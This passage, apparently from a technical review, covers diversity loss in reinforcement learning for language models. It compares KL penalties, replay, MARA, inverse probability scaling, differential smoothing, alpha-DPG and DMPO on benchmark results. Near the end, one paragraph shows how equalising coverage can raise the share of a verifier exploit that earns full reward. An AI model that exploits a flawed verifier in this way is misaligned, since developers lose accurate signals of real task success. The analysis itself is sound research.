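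Frontier models also produced a narrow range of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the harder graph problems correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this is due to reinforcement learning, because they don't have access to the model from before that stage of training.

The KL penalty should prevent much of this narrowing. With a binary reward, the Boltzmann target has the same pairwise diversity as the reference model at every β, so a fall in diversity means training has not reached the target. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested six penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.3, on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared these with replay, which stores one example of every distinct correct solution found during training and keeps training on the stored examples with equal weight.

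| | KL penalty, β = 0.3: pairwise diversity | KL penalty, β = 0.3: pass@8 | Replay: pairwise diversity | Replay: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry planning | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| Algebra steps | 0.099 | 0.207 | 0.039 | 0.816 |

In pantry planning, the original model already had a diversity of 0.91, and the strong penalty preserved it with no less accuracy than replay. In algebra, the penalty kept slightly more variety but left the model unable to solve most problems. In graph colouring, none of the six penalty strengths matched replay's combination of accuracy and variety. Unlike the penalty, replay can spread probability more evenly than the reference model does, but only over solutions that training has found.

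A KL penalty that matched replay's variety gave lower accuracy than replay on average across the three tasks where the original model's diversity was measurable. But the penalty did better than replay on Python and pantry planning, so the average is weak evidence about which method suits a new task.

The replay results also depend on a baseline, Dr. GRPO, that learned very little in some tasks. In Python, only 1.5% of its groups contained both passes and failures, so the reward hardly ever produced an update. The researchers then tuned the baseline's settings separately for each task. They report the new comparison for two tasks, and replay's diversity was still higher in both, by 0.71 in graph colouring and 0.47 in pantry planning.

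Replay can help even when the verifier accepts only one solution. Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 on four of six ordinary mathematics benchmarks, including a fall from 87.5% to 76.7% on AMC 2023. Adding replay brought the AMC 2023 score back up to 85.0% and gave a higher pass@32 than Dr. GRPO alone on all six benchmarks.

### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A few outputs hold most of the weight in the reweighted reference samples | The target is narrow |
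| The target is broad, but broader policies in the same network have a lower J | The network cannot represent the target |
| Starting from a larger β and then lowering it gives a broader policy with a higher J | Optimisation stopped elsewhere |
| With a binary reward, pass@k on training prompts is reliably below the reference model's | Training missed the target and lowered the pass rate on some prompts |
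| Pass@k holds up, but pairwise diversity falls well below the target's | One correct solution is crowding out the others |
| The reference model's lead at large k disappears when someone checks the reasoning | Lucky guesses inflated its score |

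## Changing the target or the divergence to keep more correct outputs

A developer whose model has lost correct answers can change the target distribution or the divergence that training minimises. If the target itself is narrow, changing the divergence won't help. A new target may not help either if training never brings the model close to it.

### Paying more for rare correct outputs

With a binary reward, the Boltzmann target keeps B five times as common as C at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues change this by giving rare correct outputs a bonus. Under the ratio rule, two outputs are equally likely when the rarer one's extra reward is β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. The method follows from this:

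1. Set a reward threshold for a good output.
2. Choose an anchor z, the good output with the highest reference probability.
3. Give every good output y the reward r(z) + β[log p(z) − log p(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.

Multiplying p(y) by exp(new reward/β) then cancels p(y) and leaves p(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good output. GX-Chen and colleagues call this method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA).

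In the four-output example with β = 0.1, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. C gets a bonus of 0.1 ln 5 ≈ 0.161, which raises its reward to 1.161, and the target gives B and C half the probability each. At β = 0.5 the bonus is 0.805, and it raises the pass rate from 0.760 to 0.841 because it moves probability to C from A and D as well as from B.

With graded rewards, MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold. B is still the anchor, with a reward of 0.8, so at β = 0.1 MARA lowers C's reward from 1.0 to 0.961. C's share of the target falls from 54% to 44%.

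For good outputs, the new reward minus the usual KL penalty is a constant minus β log policy(y), which doesn't depend on the reference model. MARA therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus on good outputs and keeps the penalty on bad ones. The entropy bonus is proportional to β, so at β = 0.001 it pulls the good outputs only weakly towards equal shares. In practice, the program picks the anchor from each batch, and C gets no bonus in a batch where it is the only good output.

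On the task of printing 1 or 2 at random, nearly all ordinary runs ended up printing only one of the numbers, but many MARA runs printed both about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer creative questions, scoring answers with one reward model during training and a different one afterwards.

| | Training reward | Reward from the second model | Distinct kinds of answer |
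|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 in the third column and 0.25 in the last, so the reverse-KL version's lead in variety is within the noise. Neither version improved on GRPO in a measure of variety in meaning.

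MARA equalises the probabilities of complete responses rather than of distinct solutions, so a solution that the model can word in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of one that it can word in only one way. This may have happened when GX-Chen and colleagues applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, against 6,569 for the existing method, but its count of structurally dissimilar molecules was lower, at 59 against 67.

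Adding a bonus of β log w(y) to the reward has the same effect on the target as multiplying the reference probability by w(y), so a developer can reshape the reference model instead. In SAGE, Lee and colleagues use the model's uncertainty to find points in the reasoning where several continuations look plausible, then shift the reference towards the less common ones at those points.

### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

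*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. The method treats this probability as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the gradient would be zero, because the average of r/π is the sum of the rewards, which doesn't depend on the policy.

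In a network with one adjustable score per output, the usual gradient changes the score of output i at the rate πᵢ(rᵢ − mean reward), which favours outputs that are already common. After the division, the rate is

rᵢ − πᵢ × (sum of all rewards)

It reaches zero when each output's probability is proportional to its reward. With the graded rewards in the example, A gets 25% (0.6/2.4), B 33%, C 42% and D 0%. With the binary reward, B and C get 50% each.

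The same expression is the gradient of Σ rᵢ log πᵢ, so with exact gradients the method minimises the forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. This changes both the target and the divergence. The paper attributes the improvement to correcting the objective, but its experiments can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The target can also put most of the probability on low-reward outcomes when there are many of them. If one outcome earns a reward of 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1 each, the best outcome gets only 9% of the probability. The method works best when rewards are binary or poor outcomes score close to zero.

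The program estimates an outcome's probability by its frequency in the group of samples. If B appears seven times in a group of eight and C appears once, each B receives a reward of 8/7 and the single C receives 8, so the two solutions get equal total reward. If C doesn't appear in a group, it receives no reward, and the method does nothing to bring it back.

The main test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, all of which a program can list. The figures are the share of these answers that appeared in the trained model's samples. FlowRL also trains a model toward a distribution based on the reward.

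| | Causal graphs | 3D reconstruction | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but they come from tasks made for the purpose and depend heavily on the settings. On causal graphs, groups of four samples recovered only 17.6%, barely more than GRPO. Larger groups recovered between 26% and 44%, with no steady trend as group size or the program's lower limit on estimated frequencies changed. The headline figure for causal graphs comes from the best of the fifteen combinations of settings.

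A smaller experiment had two equally rewarded outcomes, one reachable by 35 paths through a grid and the other by seven. The policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training but ended up reaching the 35-path outcome almost every time. With inverse probability scaling, the policy kept reaching both outcomes but still settled on a few of the paths to each. The method preserves only differences between what the developer has defined as separate outcomes.

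### Differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues treat correct and incorrect responses differently. They change the reward to

- r(y) − γ₊ log p(y) for a correct response
- r(y) + γ₋ log p(y) for an incorrect one

where γ₊ and γ₋ are positive constants. Since log p(y) is negative, correct responses gain reward and incorrect ones lose it, and in both cases the change is largest for rare responses.

With a KL penalty of strength β, this makes the target proportional to p(y)^(1 − γ₊/β) among correct responses. Setting γ₊ = β makes them all equally likely, as MARA does. At γ₊ = β/2, B is √5 (about 2.2) times as common as C, and if γ₊ exceeds β, C becomes more common than B. Among incorrect responses the exponent is 1 + γ₋/β, which concentrates the remaining failures on the most common incorrect responses.

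Gai and colleagues justify the split with a theorem. They claim that, for any entropy bonus applied to all responses, differential smoothing can do at least as well on both accuracy and variety without moving further from the base model. They measure variety as the sum of squared shares among correct responses, minus 1, so a smaller value means more variety. However, the inequality as printed goes the other way, and the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

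Their algorithm, DS-GRPO, adds the terms to GRPO's advantages and uses the current policy's log-probabilities instead of the base model's. Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, it improved on GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points at one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points at 64. In one comparison with the base model, the gains depended on the number of attempts:

| Gain over the base model (points) | 1 attempt | 64 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
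|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | −3.8 |
| DS-GRPO | +12.7 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +1.6 |

DS-GRPO stayed ahead of the base model even at 8,192 attempts, where GRPO had fallen behind. It was slightly worse than GRPO between 16 and 128 attempts, so the improvement isn't quite as uniform as Gai and colleagues claim.

The next table gives the new targets for the four-output example.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean graded reward | Pass rate | KL from reference (nats) |
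|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA, binary reward, β = 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.046 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| MARA, binary reward, β = 0.1 | <0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.500 | <0.0001 | 0.900 | 0.9999 | 1.50 |
| Inverse probability scaling, graded reward | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.806 |
| Inverse probability scaling, binary reward | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.900 | 1 | 1.50 |
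| Differential smoothing, binary reward, β = 0.1, γ₊ = γ₋ = 0.05 | <0.0001 | 0.691 | 0.309 | <0.0001 | 0.862 | 0.9999 | 1.27 |

### Choosing the distance to the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered model as the target and change the divergence.

An ordinary language model always gives failures some probability, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite, while the forward KL is finite.

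The α-divergences form a continuous family between these two:

D = [1 − Σ policy(y)^α × target(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

D approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, a failing output adds nothing to the sum, so D stays finite.

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that D splits into a part for failures and a part for the mix of correct outputs. If s is the policy's pass rate,

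D = (1 − s^α) / [α(1 − α)] + s^α × D(mix of correct outputs, target)

As α approaches 1, the penalty for failures grows without limit while the penalty for an uneven mix stays finite. Take one policy that passes 90% of the time and keeps B and C in their reference proportions, and another that passes 99% of the time but produces C in only 1% of its passes:

| | Forward KL (α → 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
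|---|---|---|---|
| 90% pass rate, reference mix | 0.105 | 0.205 | 1.005 |
| 99% pass rate, C in 1% of passes | 0.335 | 0.223 | 0.250 |

The broader policy is closer to the target at α = 0 and slightly closer at α = 0.5, but the more accurate policy is much closer at α = 0.9.

A network that can represent the filtered model has the same optimum at every α below 1, so the choice of α matters only when the network is too limited or training stops early. The network that cannot separate A from B is too limited. At α = 0, its best fit passes 44% of the time, the same as after one round of filtered fine-tuning. At α = 0.5, its best fit gives A 0.417, B 0.208 and C 0.375, for a pass rate of 58%, exactly as two rounds do. In general, this network's best fit at α matches the result of 1/(1 − α) rounds, so raising α, like repeating the filter, increases accuracy but reduces the probability of B.

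### The update rule in α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues' algorithm, α-DPG, is a distributional policy gradient method, meaning that it trains the policy on its own samples to match an explicit target. It gives each sample the pseudo-reward

(target(y)/policy(y))^(1−α) − 1

and then updates as ordinary policy-gradient training does. A failure always gets −1, because its target probability is zero. A correct output gets more when the policy produces it less often than the target would.

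When ordinary gradient ascent reached a pass rate of 0.760, its policy produced B 71.5% of the time and C 4.5%. At α = 0, B's pseudo-reward is 0.17 and C's is 2.70. At α = 0.5, they are 0.08 and 0.92. At α = 0.999, both are within about 0.001 of zero, so the update distinguishes only passes from failures. Adding a baseline turns the update into REINFORCE with a binary reward.

At α = 0, the weight cancels the policy's probability in the average and leaves the forward-KL gradient. Filtered fine-tuning has the same gradient, but it draws a fixed set of samples from the reference model. α-DPG keeps drawing new samples from the current policy, whose samples pass more often.

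α-DPG needs the target's probability for each sample, which is the reference probability divided by the reference pass rate s₀. It estimates s₀ from as few as four policy samples per problem by averaging the ratio of reference to policy probability over all samples, counting failures as zero. The estimate has a minimum of 0.0001. Kruszewski and colleagues tried calculating s₀ beforehand from 128 reference samples and found no clear advantage.

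Variance is a bigger problem. When the policy has nearly lost a correct output, the rare sample that contains it gets a very large weight. This makes training unstable when α is about 0.5 or less, unless the weights are capped. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the pseudo-reward at 10. In the example at α = 0, C reaches the cap once its probability falls below 1.5%. Below that, the average push towards C shrinks in proportion to its probability, so the cap weakens the correction most when C is closest to being lost.

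### The Lean experiments

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. They used 10,000 solvable problems from Lean Workbook and held back 200 of them for testing. A response earned 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. They trained a model with each method for 200 steps of 512 responses, then drew 256 attempts at each test problem.

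The baselines included Dr. GRPO with and without a KL penalty, three other policy-gradient methods (RLOO, ReMax and GPG), training that rewards pass@k directly, and a method that gives unlikely correct proofs a higher reward.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| Dr. GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Higher reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
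| ReMax | 69.6% | 84.5% |
| Dr. GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Models trained with low α generally solve the most problems in 256 attempts, while those trained with high α do about as well as the policy-gradient methods on a single attempt. The model with the best coverage scores about 8 points lower on a single attempt than Dr. GRPO without a penalty. Which model is more useful depends on the number of attempts, because the starting model had caught up with unpenalised Dr. GRPO by 16 attempts.

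Smaller differences mean less, because one problem is worth half a point. The model trained with α = 0.25 solves four more problems than the starting model and fifteen more than unpenalised Dr. GRPO. As α rises from 0.95 to 0.98, the number solved goes from 169 to 172, then 163, then 167. This variation gives some idea of the noise, and the good result at α = 0.96 may be partly luck.

The proofs also became less varied at high α. The entropy of the lemmas they used was 4.1 nats for the starting model, 3.9 at α = 0.25, 2.5 at α = 0.999 and 2.6 for unpenalised Dr. GRPO. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

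Low α may keep more coverage partly because it changes the model less. Pass@1 rose by only 7 points with low α, against 15 with Dr. GRPO, and an earlier checkpoint of the Dr. GRPO run might have had similar coverage at the same accuracy. Comparisons at nearly equal accuracy are more informative. ReMax and α = 0.96 differ by 0.1 points at one attempt and by three problems at 256, a small advantage for α-DPG at best. The method that rewards unlikely proofs does about as well as α = 0.9, though it drew 32 responses per problem during training instead of four.

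### Other divergences, in the penalty and within a group

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also connect the fall in pass@k with reverse KL, but they keep reward maximisation and replace the penalty for leaving the reference model with one that favours coverage, such as the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint).

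With a binary reward, none of these penalties changes the relative probability of B and C at the optimum. All these divergences have the form Σ p(y) f(policy(y)/p(y)) for some smooth, strictly convex f. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives f′(policy(y)/p(y)) = (r(y) − constant)/β. The ratio of policy to reference therefore depends only on the reward, so two correct outputs keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference.

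The penalty can still change the course of training. Suppose a policy with one score per output produces B almost every time and C once in a million. A reverse-KL penalty raises C's score at a rate of only 0.000012β, because the rate is proportional to C's current probability. A forward-KL penalty raises it at 0.05β, about 4,000 times as fast. Estimating the forward KL from reference samples also keeps C in the training data. But A makes up half of those samples, so the penalty raises the score of A, which fails, ten times as fast as C's.

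In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the idea within each group of samples. Their method, DMPO, gives each response in the group a target share proportional to exp(reward/T), where T is a temperature. It calculates the policy's share from each response's average log-probability per token, then adds the squared difference between the two shares to GRPO's loss. The researchers chose squared error over forward KL because the forward-KL gradient can explode when the policy gives a response almost no probability.

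DMPO was tested on hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, where many answers are valid but few are close to the best. The quality ratio used in these tests compares a model's solutions with near-optimal ones from conventional solvers.

| | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Quality ratio, problems in text | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Quality ratio, problems in images | 38.4% | 43.1% |

DMPO also improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0% and performance on unrelated tasks by 2.3%. However, the quality ratio measures how good the solutions are, not how many different ones the model can find.

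DMPO is also weak evidence about forward KL, because squared error treats the two distributions symmetrically and the method changes the target as well. The group target leaves out the reference model, so equally rewarded responses get equal shares, as in MARA. Matching the shares within a group also doesn't make the policy sample responses in proportion to exp(reward/T), although the paper claims it does. Two 500-token responses whose average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.01 have nearly equal shares in the group, but the policy produces one about 150 times as often as the other.

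### Whether the target or the divergence is to blame

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible model can match its target under either direction of KL, so the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" are little help in predicting where training should end. On their project page, they describe collapse as the natural result of correctly matching the target. Kruszewski and colleagues argue almost the opposite. They blame the use of a particular divergence and a limited network to approximate the target, and say the fault "lies not in the target distribution itself".

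The type of reward partly determines whether the target explains the collapse. With graded rewards and a small β, the target can be narrow enough to do so by itself. With a binary reward, the target can't explain why a trained model is less varied than the one it started from, although GX-Chen and colleagues can fairly object that the reference model's mix of correct answers was already uneven.

Few experiments change the target or the divergence while holding the other fixed. The Lean runs do hold the target fixed, and coverage fell as α rose, so the divergence clearly affects what a run of this length produces. The runs do not show that the network's limits cause this effect. In Dr. GRPO with β = 0.1, the target passes 99.6% of the time on any problem that the starting model solves once in a hundred attempts, but the trained model's pass@1 was 60.7%. At α = 0 the target always passes, and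 pass@1 was 61.8%. Both runs stopped far from their optimum, so the path of training matters at least as much as the optimum itself.

GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the KL penalty didn't stop models from collapsing on the 1-or-2 task, and that MARA worked with either direction of the penalty. This is evidence against reversing the penalty as a way to prevent collapse, but it doesn't test α-DPG, because a forward KL from the reference model and a forward KL from the filtered model are different objectives. Neither group used the other's method as a baseline.

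Kruszewski and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help, in which α starts low and rises gradually during training. If this run ended with more coverage than one with a high α throughout, the training path would be responsible for the lower coverage. If both ended with the same coverage, the network's limits would be responsible. The disagreement has also narrowed a little. GX-Chen and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), that the regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises.

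### When equal coverage is a mistake

Reference probabilities carry information about quality that a verifier may miss. A correct proof that the reference model almost never writes may be needlessly long or hard to follow, but MARA still gives it as much probability as the clearest proof.

The danger is greater when the verifier has a flaw. Suppose that one correct solution makes up 27% of the reference model's outputs and one exploit makes up 3%, and that both earn a reward of 1. Filtering leaves the exploit at 10% of passing outputs, but MARA raises it to 50%. If the 27% were instead spread over 270 equally likely correct solutions, MARA would cut the exploit's share to 0.4%. To predict MARA's effect, a developer would need to know how many different correct solutions and exploits the model can produce, which is hard to find out for an exploit that nobody has noticed.

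Some tasks also have few correct answers to cover. Gai and colleagues calculated the average number of distinct solutions per problem in four tasks, then measured how an entropy bonus on all responses changed pass@8.

| | Solutions per problem | Effect of the entropy bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
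| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to set a threshold, and they differ in more than the number of solutions. The pattern is still a reason to count the distinct solutions in a sample of problems before training for extra variety, especially with a bonus on every response, which also spreads probability over wrong answers. Differential smoothing avoids this by rewarding variety only among correct responses, and it improved on GRPO in both mathematics and Countdown.
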